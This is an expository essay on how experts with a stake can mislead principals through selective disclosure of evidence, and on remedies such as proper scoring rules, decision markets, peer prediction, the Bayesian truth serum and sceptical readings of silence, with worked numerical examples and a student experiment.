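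Suppose an expert flips a coin that favours tails 100 times and gets 33 heads and 67 tails. To argue that the coin favours heads, the expert can show all 33 heads and 17 of the tails, and say that there were only 50 flips. This looks like a typical result from a coin that favours heads, and more natural than a set of heads alone. A principal who doesn't know how many flips there were cannot distinguish this expert from an honest one with 50 flips. If the principal knew there were 100, they would infer that the other 50 were tails.

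Stronger evidence makes it harder to mislead by selection. If each coin landed on its favoured side 99 times in 100, an expert with 100 flips of the tails coin would typically have a single head and could imitate only a very small sample from the heads coin. Gao finds that evidence whose most informative outcomes separate the possible states well partly makes up for the receiver not knowing the sample size. Gao also notes that extra data helps the sender persuade whether or not it is informative, so senders may collect too much of it when it is cheap.

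Farina and colleagues examine a simple version in which the expert shows one item with two possible values and only the expert knows N, the size of the pool. Their main predictions about the effect of a larger pool still hold.

### When selection destroys trust

Selection can hurt even a principal who reasons correctly about it, because the right response may be to reject good advice. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows this for proposals rather than evidence. A proposer who knows which policies are available offers one, and a responder accepts it or keeps the status quo. In the paper's example, a policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, and x averages 1, so a policy picked at random benefits each of them by 1 on average.

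If the responder can never evaluate the proposal, the proposer picks the policy with the highest x. With three available policies, the highest x averages 1.83, and the responder accepts because the expected gain is small but positive. With four, it averages 2.08, so the responder expects to lose and rejects every proposal, although most of the available policies would have benefited both sides.

A small chance that the responder can evaluate the proposal restores only some of the trust. Suppose there are eight policies and the responder can evaluate the proposal one time in four. About 84 per cent of the time, the proposer, afraid of being found out, offers a policy that benefits both sides. But a responder who cannot evaluate the proposal accepts it only about 17 per cent of the time, and overall about 34 per cent of proposals pass. The proposer would do about 55 per cent better if the policy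 were picked at random. An expert in a similar position could gain by giving up the power to select evidence, provided the principal could confirm this.

### An experiment with 414 students

The theory assumes that experts show the evidence that helps them most and that principals correct exactly for this selection. Farina and colleagues tested both assumptions on 414 undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University. In their game, an urn is red or yellow with equal probability, and each ball in it is marked with one of four letters.

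| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The expert sees the colour of the urn and the letters on N balls drawn from it, and can show up to K of the balls to the principal. The principal then guesses the probability that the urn is red. The expert earns one point for each percentage point of that guess, so every expert wants the principal to believe "red". The more accurate the guess, the greater the principal's chance of winning 100 points. The researchers ran six versions, in which K was 1 or 3 and N was equal to K, 10 or 50. Both players knew N and K. Each student played only one version and kept the same role for 30 rounds, with partners reshuffled every round. The analysis uses the last 15 rounds, when the students had had time to learn. The experiment measures what people learn from selected evidence when no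 contract rewards the expert for accuracy.

The urn table shows how much the size of the expert's pool should matter. A single ball marked A, drawn at random, makes it 82 per cent probable that the urn is red. If the expert always shows the best ball, an A chosen from ten balls makes red 60 per cent probable, and an A chosen from 50 leaves it at 50 per cent, because even a yellow urn almost always yields at least one A in 50 draws. Three balls marked A are stronger evidence. They make red 99 per cent probable if the expert had only those three, 93 per cent if the expert had ten and 53 per cent if the expert had 50.

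Farina and colleagues measure learning by the correlation between the colour of the urn and the principal's guess. A correlation of 0 means the guesses carry no information about the colour, and 1 means they match it perfectly. They also calculated the correlation that an ideal principal would have achieved by knowing how the experts in that version behaved on average. This separates the information in what the experts showed from the mistakes the principals made in reading it.

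| K (balls that can be shown) | N (balls held) | Predicted correlation | For an ideal principal | For the actual principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The results broadly follow the theory. When the expert could show three balls, the information in the shown sets rose as the pool grew from three balls to ten, then fell steeply at 50. The fall is statistically clear, but the significance of the rise depends on how the researchers run the test. The actual principals gained almost nothing from the rise. Being able to see three balls instead of one helped a great deal when the expert had ten, but not when the expert had 50.

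The results depart most from the theory in the version where experts show one ball out of 50. The theory predicted a correlation of 0.06, but the evidence the experts showed contained enough information for 0.38. The principals used only part of that information but still reached 0.23.

### Experts who would not mislead

Most experts showed evidence selectively. When they held ten or 50 balls, they used at least 95 per cent of the available places and mostly showed their best letters. When they could have shown everything, they left about a third of the places empty, so they concealed more than the theory predicts. About a quarter of all experts followed the predicted strategy exactly in all of the last 15 rounds, and 56 per cent did so in at least 80 per cent of those rounds.

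The extra information came largely from a minority whom Farina and colleagues call *deception-averse*. When the urn was red, these experts showed their best balls like everyone else. When it was yellow, they held back their good balls and often showed their worst, even though good ones would have earned them more. Every ball was genuine, so they could not have lied in either case, but they seem to have disliked using genuine evidence to create a false impression.

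When experts showed three balls out of 50, the researchers classed 17 per cent of them as deception-averse and 71 per cent as close to the predicted strategy. An ideal principal would have reached a correlation of 0.90 using the deception-averse experts' selections and 0.48 using the others'. The deception-averse experts earned less as a result, about 51 points a round instead of 65. When experts showed three balls out of ten, 9 per cent were deception-averse, and they earned 32 points instead of 60.

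This is evidence that some experts prefer to be honest even when they have a stake in the result. The same preference makes a flat fee workable when the expert has no stake. But the stake here was small. A hundred points were worth $1.20 to an expert, so avoiding deception cost about 17 cents a round in one version and 34 cents in the other. The experiment does not show how many of these students would have given up a large commission. Even with so little money at stake, most experts selected the evidence that paid them best, and a principal facing a single expert cannot tell whether that expert is one of them.

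### Principals who discount too little

The principals understood that they should be more cautious when the expert had a larger pool to choose from. When the expert had only one ball and showed an A, they guessed on average that red was 82 per cent probable, which is exactly right. When the expert had chosen the A from 50 balls, their average guess fell substantially, to 64 per cent, but was still above the 50 per cent that would be right if every expert simply showed the best ball.

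Some of that remaining confidence was justified, because experts who were averse to deception made an A more informative than the theory assumes. Farina and colleagues therefore compared each guess with the best guess given how the experts had actually behaved. The guesses were too high on average in all six versions, by 5 to 12 percentage points. When the expert had shown every ball, the principals overestimated by about 5 points in the one-ball version and showed no clear bias in the three-ball version. When the expert could have shown every ball but showed none, the principals overestimated by about 10 points with one ball and 15 with three.

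Selection and concealment thus produced errors of similar size, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common. The researchers can account for the pattern by assuming that some principals are fully sceptical while others give the evidence a *face-value reading*, treating the shown items as a random draw and inferring nothing from the missing ones.

*An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which decision-makers also did not allow enough for manipulation by a persuader. They could still benefit from the manipulation, as the theory predicts. Selected evidence can contain more information than random evidence, as it did with five coin flips, and a reader who doesn't fully correct for the selection may keep some of the gain.

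### Rules that might limit selection

A common remedy for concealment is mandatory disclosure, such as the rules in some places that make restaurants display their hygiene grades. The equivalent in the experiment would be a rule that the expert must show exactly K balls. Farina and colleagues doubt that this would help much. Experts with ten or 50 balls already showed nearly as many as they could, so the rule would change almost nothing, and they could still pick the best ones.

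Even when the expert can show everything, compulsory disclosure can remove useful information. Some deception-averse experts conveyed that the urn was yellow by withholding a good ball, which the rule would force them to show. The researchers estimate that compulsory disclosure would lower the correlation for an ideal principal from 0.46 to 0.44 with one ball, and from 0.73 to 0.69 with three. Real principals might still benefit from the rule, because they make smaller mistakes when the expert has hidden nothing. In a simulation of the one-ball version, the correlation stayed at 0.32 if principals kept guessing as before, and rose to 0.34 if their average guess became correct. Compulsory disclosure helps less when more of the experts are deception-averse.

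A direct ban on selection would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to prove that the expert picked the items to mislead. The principal could instead ask for more items, as an employer does by requiring two letters of recommendation rather than one. Raising K never makes the evidence less informative, but it takes more of the principal's time, which may be why K was limited. The expert could also summarize the evidence, as a nutrition label does, but a summary loses detail and someone has to verify it.

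The principal could instead decide which items the expert must show. Fishman and Hagerty found that rules limiting an informed party's discretion can, in some circumstances, make disclosures more informative and so lead to better decisions. With ten coin flips, a principal who asks for the fourth, sixth and ninth can take the answers at face value, and will identify the bias 74 per cent of the time instead of 65. But with five flips, asking for three specific ones would lower the figure from 79 per cent to 74. The principal also needs a numbered list of what the expert holds to make such a request, and Grace's principal does not have one.

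## Paying for correct answers: what the answer is compared with

A principal who can check the answer doesn't need to control which evidence the expert shows. The fee can depend on whether the answer was right, and the expert can keep the evidence private. But the principal can compare the answer only with something they can see. This could be a later outcome, an opinion they already hold, the answers of other experts or, at some expense, the findings of their own investigation.

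### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

If an outcome will settle the question, the principal can ask for the probability of "yes" and pay according to a *scoring rule*, a formula that compares the reported probability with what happens. One of the oldest is the quadratic score, or Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

score = 1 − (outcome − report)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Suppose the expert believes that yes has a probability of 0.7. If the expert reports 0.7, they earn 0.91 if the answer is yes and 0.51 if it is no, which averages 0.79. If they report 1, they earn 1 or 0, which averages only 0.7.

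Honesty is best for any belief. An expert who believes p and reports r expects to earn

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it costs the expert money unless r equals p. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, as here, an honest report earns more on average than any other.

Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. For example, a principal might pay r if the answer is yes and 1 − r if it is no. The table shows what an expert who believes the probability of yes is 0.7 would expect to earn.

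| Report | Quadratic score | Simple payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the simple payment, the expert does best to claim certainty.

The quadratic score also rewards study. An expert who knows nothing can report 0.5 and expect a score of 0.75. If studying the question would move the expert's belief to either 0.9 or 0.1, the expected score rises to 0.91. At $1,000 a point, the expert will study if the work costs less than $160. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove a much more general result in *Buying Opinions*. When the fee can depend on the outcome, the principal can get the expert to acquire any available information the principal wants and report it honestly, even though nobody can verify the research.

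The principal need not pay more than the work costs the expert, as long as the expert is indifferent to risk and accepts penalties. In the example, the principal could subtract $750 from every fee, so that an ignorant expert would expect to earn nothing. An expert who reports 0.9 would then receive $240 if the answer is yes and owe $560 if it is no. Many advisers would refuse those terms. Without penalties, the expert may earn more than the work costs. A risk-averse expert will also want extra pay for bearing the risk.

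A stake distorts the report, but the principal can reduce the distortion by raising the fee. Suppose the expert gains 20 cents for each percentage point of probability that the principal assigns to yes, and the principal believes whatever the expert reports. If the fee is $100 times the quadratic score, an expert who believes 0.7 will report 0.8. If it is $1,000 times the score, the expert will report 0.71. The principal only has to know that the fee is large compared with the stake, whereas they had to know the stake's exact size when no outcome was available.

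Under such a contract, the principal never has to look at any evidence, so Grace's difficulty arises only for questions that no timely outcome will settle. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives as examples the effects of a policy, which nobody can observe directly, and political or economic events in the distant future. A bonus that depends on what happens in 2100 gives an expert little reason to work harder today. Moral questions also have this problem, since no event will show whether a policy was just.

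### Experts who won't admit ignorance

Many experts work more for their reputation than for a fee set by a formula, and comparing their answers with the truth may not keep such experts honest. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models competent and incompetent experts who face answerable or unanswerable questions. Only a competent expert facing an answerable question learns the answer.

Suppose half of the experts are competent, half of the questions are answerable, and yes and no are equally likely. If everyone were honest, all the incompetent experts would say "I don't know", and so would the competent ones with unanswerable questions. A client who hears that answer should put the chance that the expert is competent at one in three. An expert who guesses instead will be right half the time, and will then look certain to be competent. Even if a wrong guess reduced the client's estimate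 to zero, the average after guessing would be one in two, so experts who don't know the answer guess.

Backus and Little find that it can help to check whether the question was answerable instead of whether the answer was correct. Only a competent expert can tell when a question is unanswerable, so if the client later learns that it was, a confident answer exposes the expert who gave it. Other experts in the field could tell the client that the question was unanswerable without having to answer it themselves. A scoring rule deals with the problem more directly by letting experts express doubt without penalty. With the quadratic score, an expert who has no idea earns 0.75 by reporting 0.5 but averages 0.5 by reporting a guess as certain.

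### When only one plan has an outcome

When the question is whether to follow a plan, as in one of Grace's examples, only the plan the principal chooses will have an outcome. Suppose plan A would succeed with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.1. The principal asks for both probabilities, follows the plan with the better forecast, and scores the forecast for that plan.

An honest expert gets A chosen and expects a score of 0.75. If the expert instead gives the true figure for B but claims that A has only a 0.05 chance, B is chosen and the expert expects 0.91. The lie about A doesn't lower the score, because nobody tries A. The expected quadratic score is highest for events that are nearly certain, so the expert prefers a plan that will predictably fail to one that might succeed.

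The same flaw affects *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each available option, and the organisers cancel bets on the options not chosen. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar and the trader is paid for correcting the solar forecast.

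Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the principal's choice follows from the forecasts without any randomness, no scoring formula can make honesty about every plan strictly best for a single expert. Chen and colleagues extended this to decision markets, where every plan must have some chance of being chosen. In their proof, two experts disagree only about a plan that the principal will never try. Both expect the same score from any given report, so the same report is best for both, but it can be honest for at most one of them.

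Chen and colleagues also show that a little randomness in the principal's choice solves the problem, if the principal divides the score by the probability that the chosen plan had of being picked. Suppose the principal follows the plan with the better forecast 99 times in 100 and the other plan once. An honest expert then expects 0.75 + 0.91 = 1.66, the sum of the scores for both plans, whichever plan the principal favours. Claiming that A has a 0.05 chance lowers the expected total to about 1.46. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question from each exam. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be marked and the questions less likely to be marked count for more.

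In this example, the lottery lowers the principal's chance of success only slightly, from 50 per cent to 49.6 per cent. But the principal must be willing to follow B when the lottery selects it, and then to pay the expert 100 times the usual score. Few people could credibly promise this if B could be disastrous. When several experts report at once, the lottery is sometimes unnecessary. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that the experts' uncertainty about one another's reports can replace it, because no expert can be sure which option the reports will favour.

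The principal can also avoid the lottery by asking only for a recommendation. If the expert receives $100 when the recommended plan succeeds, recommending A is worth $50 and recommending B is worth $10. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable payment exists for many kinds of preferences, including a preference for the highest expected value. The principal learns which plan is best but not how good it is.

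Often the alternative to a project is to do nothing, so if the expert advises against it, no outcome shows whether that advice was right. Gromb and Martimort (2007), in *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise*, work out the cheapest contract for such cases when the expert has no stake and the payer cannot impose fines. Suppose a project has a 40 per cent chance of success, and the expert can do work that costs them 30 to get a good or bad sign that is right three times in four. The contract pays the expert 250 for recommending the project if it succeeds, nothing for recommending it if it fails, and 100 for advising against it. The expert recommends the project after a good sign, when it has a two in three chance of succeeding, and advises against it after a bad one.

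This contract does not push the expert towards either answer, but it is expensive. An expert who does the work receives 130 on average and keeps 100 after costs. The principal has to let them keep that 100 because an expert who does nothing can also expect 100 by guessing, whether they recommend the project or advise against it.

### Scoring two experts against each other

With two experts, the principal can get honest forecasts and always follow the best plan. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes paying each expert the difference between their own score and the other's. Getting the principal to choose B would raise both scores equally, so neither expert would gain from it.

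Suppose both experts say that A has a 0.05 chance. The principal would choose B, and both experts would expect to earn zero. But if the principal uses the more favourable forecast for each plan, either expert can get A chosen by reporting 0.5, and would expect to outscore the other by 0.45², or about 0.2. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal chooses the best plan and both experts forecast its results honestly. Their forecasts for the rejected plans may still be somewhat inaccurate.

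One expert's gain is the other's loss, so the two cannot increase their combined pay by agreeing on a lie. But the proof assumes that they know the same true probabilities and care only about the fee. Two contractors who both hope to build B could still profit by agreeing to make A look worse than it is.

### Choosing what to forecast

A scoring rule makes the expert honest about the events that the forecast covers, but an expert who chooses those events can again report selectively. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) illustrates this with a manager who may replace an old software system with a new one. The manager values each possible result in points.

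| Result | Value | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

If the expert forecasts only whether each system will at least meet its target, the old system has a 70 per cent chance and the new one 75 per cent. A manager who assumes that the results within each group are equally likely would value the old system at 7.4 and the new one at 7.75, and would switch. If the expert also separates minor from major failures, the values become 7.9 and about 7.4, and the manager keeps the old system. That is the right choice, because the full table gives values of 7.6 and 7.45. The shorter forecast therefore leads to the wrong choice, even though both forecasts are accurate.

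The manager wants the simplest forecast that includes everything relevant to the decision. Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee this from a single expert. When no detail would change the decision, the vaguest forecast is the right one, so it has to earn the most. But an expert can give the same forecast when details do matter, and the manager can't tell the difference. The example with three items had the same obstacle, since every report possible in one world was also possible in the other.

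A second expert can correct for detail that the first one leaves out. The first expert divides up the possible results, and the second may divide them further. The payments favour simpler divisions, but if the finer division changes the manager's decision, the second expert receives a bonus at the first one's expense. In equilibrium, the first expert gives the simplest division for which no further detail would change the decision, so the second has nothing to add. Hudson and colleagues assume that both experts have the same beliefs, so this works only if the second expert knows about any omitted detail.

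### The principal's own opinion

When no outcome will be observed, the principal might pay more for answers that agree with their own judgement. This achieves nothing if that judgement is based entirely on the evidence the expert shows, since the expert can choose evidence to support whatever answer they give. The principal needs a separate source of information, even a poor one.

The supervisors in Prendergast's theory of "yes men" have such a source. Robin Hanson explains the mechanism in the Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men*. A boss wants to know a number, and an employee can work to estimate it. The boss has a rougher estimate, and nobody will ever learn anything more about the number. To reward effort, the boss has to pay according to how close the two estimates are.

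Suppose the employee's research suggests that a machine will cost $80,000. If the employee knows nothing about the boss's estimate, $80,000 is also the best guess of what the boss thinks, so an honest report is the most profitable. Then a colleague mentions that the boss seems to expect about $100,000. If the employee thinks the rumour and the research are equally good guides to the boss's estimate, the most profitable report is $90,000. A boss who doesn't know about the rumour can't tell how much of the $90,000 reflects the research. The employee also has a reason to spend time finding out what the boss thinks instead of studying the machine.

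In this model, the boss should hide their opinion until the employee has reported. Hanson objects that real bosses with yes men make their views plain. He suggests they may want to display dominance, or their own superiors may judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Secrecy would also be difficult for Grace's principal, because an expert on open borders can probably guess a client's opinion from their politics.

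The fee can depend on what the principal does instead of on an opinion. Whitmeyer and Zhang give the examples of baseball scouts, who receive a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team, and headhunters, who receive a share of the salary if the client hires their candidate. The team and the client each make their own private evaluation before deciding, but everyone can see the decision. This kind of contract cannot induce every kind of research. It can also distort the decision, since a team that owes a bonus for signing a player has a reason not to sign a borderline one. *Buying Opinions* calls the situation "hopeless" if the principal has no source of information besides the expert.

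### Other experts' answers

A principal who has no outcome or useful opinion to compare an expert's answer with can hire several experts and compare their answers with each other. The obvious method, paying them for agreeing, discourages unusual answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show why in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* and propose a better method called *peer prediction*.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85 per cent of customers and a bad one satisfies 45 per cent. A dissatisfied customer concludes that the product is probably bad, but still thinks there is a 54 per cent chance that another customer is satisfied. If the fee depends on agreement with that other customer, the dissatisfied customer will claim to be satisfied.

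Peer prediction turns each report into a forecast of another person's report. A satisfied customer should think there is a 71 per cent chance that the other customer is satisfied too, so the principal treats the report "satisfied" as a forecast of 71 per cent. The principal treats "dissatisfied" as a forecast of 54 per cent, and scores either forecast with a strictly proper scoring rule. Under the quadratic score, a dissatisfied customer expects to score about 0.75 for an honest report and 0.72 for a false one. The rule no longer penalises an answer for being unusual, because the forecast already allows for that.

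This reasoning assumes that the other customer is honest. If everyone says "satisfied" whatever they experienced, saying "satisfied" is each customer's best response, and it earns 0.92. Honest customers earn only 0.78 on average. The dishonest equilibrium therefore pays better and takes less work, since nobody has to try the product.

Experts can reach such an equilibrium without meeting. Roofers who all gain from replacing roofs have an obvious answer to converge on, which is that the roof needs replacing. Experts without a stake could converge on the conventional view. In either case, the principal would see unanimous answers, just as if the evidence were overwhelming.

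Gromb and Martimort study what happens when experts do meet. Their principal can compare the experts' reports with each other and, if the project goes ahead, with its outcome. If nobody colludes, the principal does better with two experts who each gather one piece of information than with one who gathers both. Under the best contract, the principal pays an expert only when the outcome and the other expert both confirm the report. But the experts can agree to avoid conflicting reports, and the principal can bribe one of them to contradict the other and so save the second fee. When both kinds of collusion are possible, Gromb and Martimort find that the principal does better with a single expert. Publishing the reports protects the experts from the principal's collusion but does not stop them from colluding with each other.

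Peer prediction also requires the principal to know how likely one report is given another. A website can estimate these probabilities from thousands of past reviews. Nobody has comparable records of what experts concluded about open borders in cases where the right answer later became known.

### Answers that are more common than predicted

The *Bayesian truth serum* gets the missing probabilities from the respondents. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people collectively predicted.

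The product example shows why this favours honesty. If the product is bad, 55 per cent of customers are dissatisfied. Dissatisfied customers predict that 46 per cent of people will be dissatisfied and satisfied ones predict 29 per cent, so the average prediction is about 39 per cent, and "dissatisfied" is more common than predicted. If the product is good, 85 per cent are satisfied and the average prediction is about 68 per cent, so "satisfied" is more common than predicted. A dissatisfied customer thinks there is a 79 per cent chance that the product is bad, so they expect "dissatisfied" to be the surprisingly common answer.

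Prelec proves that if everyone else is truthful, truthful answers earn the highest expected score, even for people who believe they are in the minority. Peer prediction relies on the same assumption. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone else will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores zero. Coordinating this way is therefore less tempting than under peer prediction, but the principal still learns nothing from it. The original method also needs many respondents, although later researchers adapted it to small groups.

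Both methods can reveal what people honestly believe, but those beliefs may be false. If all the experts have read the same misleading studies, they will all be wrong even if they answer honestly.

### Markets without an outcome

Peer prediction and the truth serum collect separate opinions, which the principal then has to combine. A self-resolving prediction market also combines them. In the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, experts arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and announce their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few experts receive a flat fee. Each of the others is paid according to how much closer their forecast was to the final one than the previous expert's forecast was.

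Suppose the current forecast is 0.5 and an expert moves it to 0.67. The expert gains about 0.22 points if the final forecast is 0.9 and loses about 0.34 if it is 0.1. The final forecast is used in place of the outcome because the person who makes it has seen everyone else's forecasts.

An early expert might exaggerate to influence the final forecast. The flat-fee group prevents this because the final expert has information from several people whom the early expert could not observe, and that information outweighs any one person's exaggeration. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many such people are enough. If each expert has privately seen one flip of the biased coin described earlier, the formula gives 18 people. If the experts had stronger evidence, fewer people would be needed after them.

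With enough experts, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each expert prefers to be honest if the others are. The proof requires the experts to start with the same beliefs and to have evidence that is independent once the answer is fixed. Experts who rely on the same few studies would violate the second condition.

Uninformative reporting is less attractive here than in basic peer prediction. If each expert repeats the previous forecast, nobody improves on it, and only the flat-fee group earns anything. But experts could agree beforehand on another figure, such as 0.99, and the first to announce it would be paid for moving the market there.

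A simpler method is to run an ordinary prediction market and settle all bets at its final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, compares such a market to a bubble, because only the traders' expectations of one another support the price. Researchers once used this method to settle a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, because the replications were taking too long. The market had correctly predicted 75 per cent of the results. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the replications, so their accuracy is no evidence of how they would have traded if they had expected to be paid according to the final price.

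## Reading silence: when a sceptical principal learns everything

A principal who can't compare an expert's answer with an outcome, an opinion or a second expert can still learn from what the expert leaves out. If an expert who wants the answer to be "yes" holds back a document, the document probably favours "no". A *sceptical reading* treats any evidence the expert has not shown as unfavourable to the expert's side. In the simplest models, a principal who reads this way always reaches the full-evidence verdict, without paying anything extra for accuracy. This result is the most serious objection to Grace's argument.

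### Four grades

An inspector has graded a product A, B, C or D and given the seller a certificate stating the grade. The four grades are equally likely, and only the seller knows which one the product received. The product is worth $400 to a buyer if its grade is A, $300 if B, $200 if C and $100 if D. The seller can show the certificate or withhold it, but cannot alter it. The buyer pays the product's average value, given what the buyer knows. Like an expert with a stake in the outcome, the seller holds the evidence and wants the buyer to think well of the product.

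If sellers never showed their certificates, the buyer would pay $250. Sellers with an A can get $400 by showing theirs, so they do. A seller who stays silent must then have a B, C or D, and the buyer will pay only $200. That is less than a B is worth, so sellers with a B also show their certificates. The silent sellers now have a C or a D, and the buyer offers them $150, so those with a C show theirs too. Only sellers with a D are left, and the buyer pays them $100. They gain nothing by hiding their certificates, because the buyer has worked out their grade.

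Economists call this chain of inferences *unravelling*. Milgrom's proof, which he credits largely to earlier work by Sanford Grossman, covers any number of grades without going through them one at a time. A seller can always show the certificate and receive what the product is worth, so in equilibrium no seller receives less. The buyer follows Bayes' rule, so prices are right on average. If one seller received more than the product was worth, another would have to receive less. Since none does, every seller receives exactly what the product is worth.

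Vague statements don't help the seller either. If a seller proves only that the grade is "C or better", the buyer assumes a C, since a seller with a B would have said so.

In another Nash equilibrium, the seller reveals nothing and the buyer ignores whatever the seller shows. Milgrom rules it out by requiring the buyer to act sensibly on any report, even an unexpected one. For example, a buyer who sees a genuine A certificate will not keep offering $250.

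The earlier proof that no contract can reward the truth does not apply here, because only a seller with an A can show an A. The same stake that gave the expert a reason to lie under a flat fee now leads the expert to produce the evidence.

### What the inference requires

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews explanations for why sellers often keep quiet in practice. Unravelling depends on four conditions: the principal knows that the expert holds the evidence, the expert can show all of it, the principal knows which way the expert wants to sway the decision, and the principal reads silence sceptically.

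Milgrom's model assumes that the first two conditions hold. His buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The inference is much weaker when the principal can examine only a few items from a large pool, as in the coin-flip example.

Showing the evidence must also cost very little. Suppose quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and a certificate costs the seller 0.1, a tenth of the highest possible price. If every seller below some cut-off stays silent, the average quality of the silent sellers is half the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.2, a seller with quality 0.2 gets 0.1 either by showing the certificate (0.2 − 0.1) or by staying silent, so unravelling stops there and a fifth of sellers stay silent.

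Full disclosure also requires a worst possible grade. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, prove that full disclosure cannot be an equilibrium if quality has no lower limit and the seller always wants the buyer to think it higher. Whatever quality the buyer infers from silence, some sellers have worse products and are better off keeping quiet.

For silence to unravel, the informed person must also gain by revealing good news. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) consider a buyer who can prove how much they value a product before the seller names a price. A buyer who proves that it is worth $80 to them will be charged $80 and gain nothing. Staying silent can't leave the buyer worse off, so silence need not unravel, and there are equilibria with full, partial or no disclosure. An expert would be in the same position if the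 principal used the evidence to work out the lowest fee the expert would accept.

Finally, an expert who expects to have to show everything may prefer not to learn the facts. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) mentions earlier theoretical work in which sellers avoid testing their products so that nobody can later ask for the results. It also describes a model in which someone withholds good news because showing it now would make a later silence harder to explain.

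### When the expert may have nothing to show

In 2007 the US Attorney General, Alberto Gonzales, testified to the Senate about his dismissal of nine federal prosecutors. In a four-hour hearing, he said 64 times that he could not recall the answer. Hummel and colleagues use the case to illustrate a listener who is unsure of the facts and of whether the speaker knows them. A sceptical senator could not assume that each missing answer was damaging, because Gonzales might really have forgotten.

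Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often withhold information that would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In his model, investors cannot be sure that the manager has any information. Managers with good news announce it, while those with bad news stay silent and look the same to investors as managers with no information.

The size of the effect can be worked out with quality again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The expert has proof of the quality with probability *q*, and otherwise has nothing and no way to prove it. Every expert wants the principal's estimate to be as high as possible. If those with proof stay silent whenever quality is below a cut-off *t*, there are two kinds of silent expert:

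- those with no proof, who make up 1 − q of all experts and have an average quality of ½
- those hiding proof of a quality below t, who make up qt of all experts and have an average quality of t/2

The principal's estimate after silence is the average over both groups:

[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

An expert whose quality is exactly t must be indifferent between showing the proof and hiding it, so this estimate must equal t. Multiplying out gives

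qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Probability that the expert has proof | Cut-off | How often the expert is silent | Share of silent experts who are hiding proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When q is 0.5, unravelling begins as before but soon stops. If the principal took silence to mean average quality, every expert with proof of quality above 0.5 would show it. The average quality of the silent experts would then fall to about 0.417, so experts with proof of quality between 0.417 and 0.5 would show it too. That would lower the average to about 0.414, where it would stay because experts without proof remain silent even when their quality is high.

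Even a small doubt about whether the expert has proof lets some experts hide it. If 99 experts in 100 have proof, those in the bottom 9 per cent can hide it. To reduce that share to 1 per cent, the principal would have to be about 99.99 per cent sure that the expert had proof.

The principal should therefore not treat every silence as the worst possible news. When q is 0.9, doing so would make every expert with proof reveal it, but the principal would badly misjudge the tenth of experts who have none. If the harm from a wrong estimate is the square of the error, the average harm is 0.033 under this policy and 0.046 if the principal takes silence to mean average quality. The equilibrium estimate of 0.24 brings the average harm down to 0.019, the lowest that any estimate can achieve.

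The choice of expert also matters when the principal is unsure what the expert knows. According to Hummel and colleagues, a principal who is sure that the expert knows the facts can learn everything from a disloyal expert as easily as from a loyal one. When the principal is unsure, an expert whose interests are closer to the principal's is sometimes strictly better. The pattern of concealment can also change if the expert does not always want a higher estimate. The expert may then hide evidence at both extremes and disclose only what lies between them.

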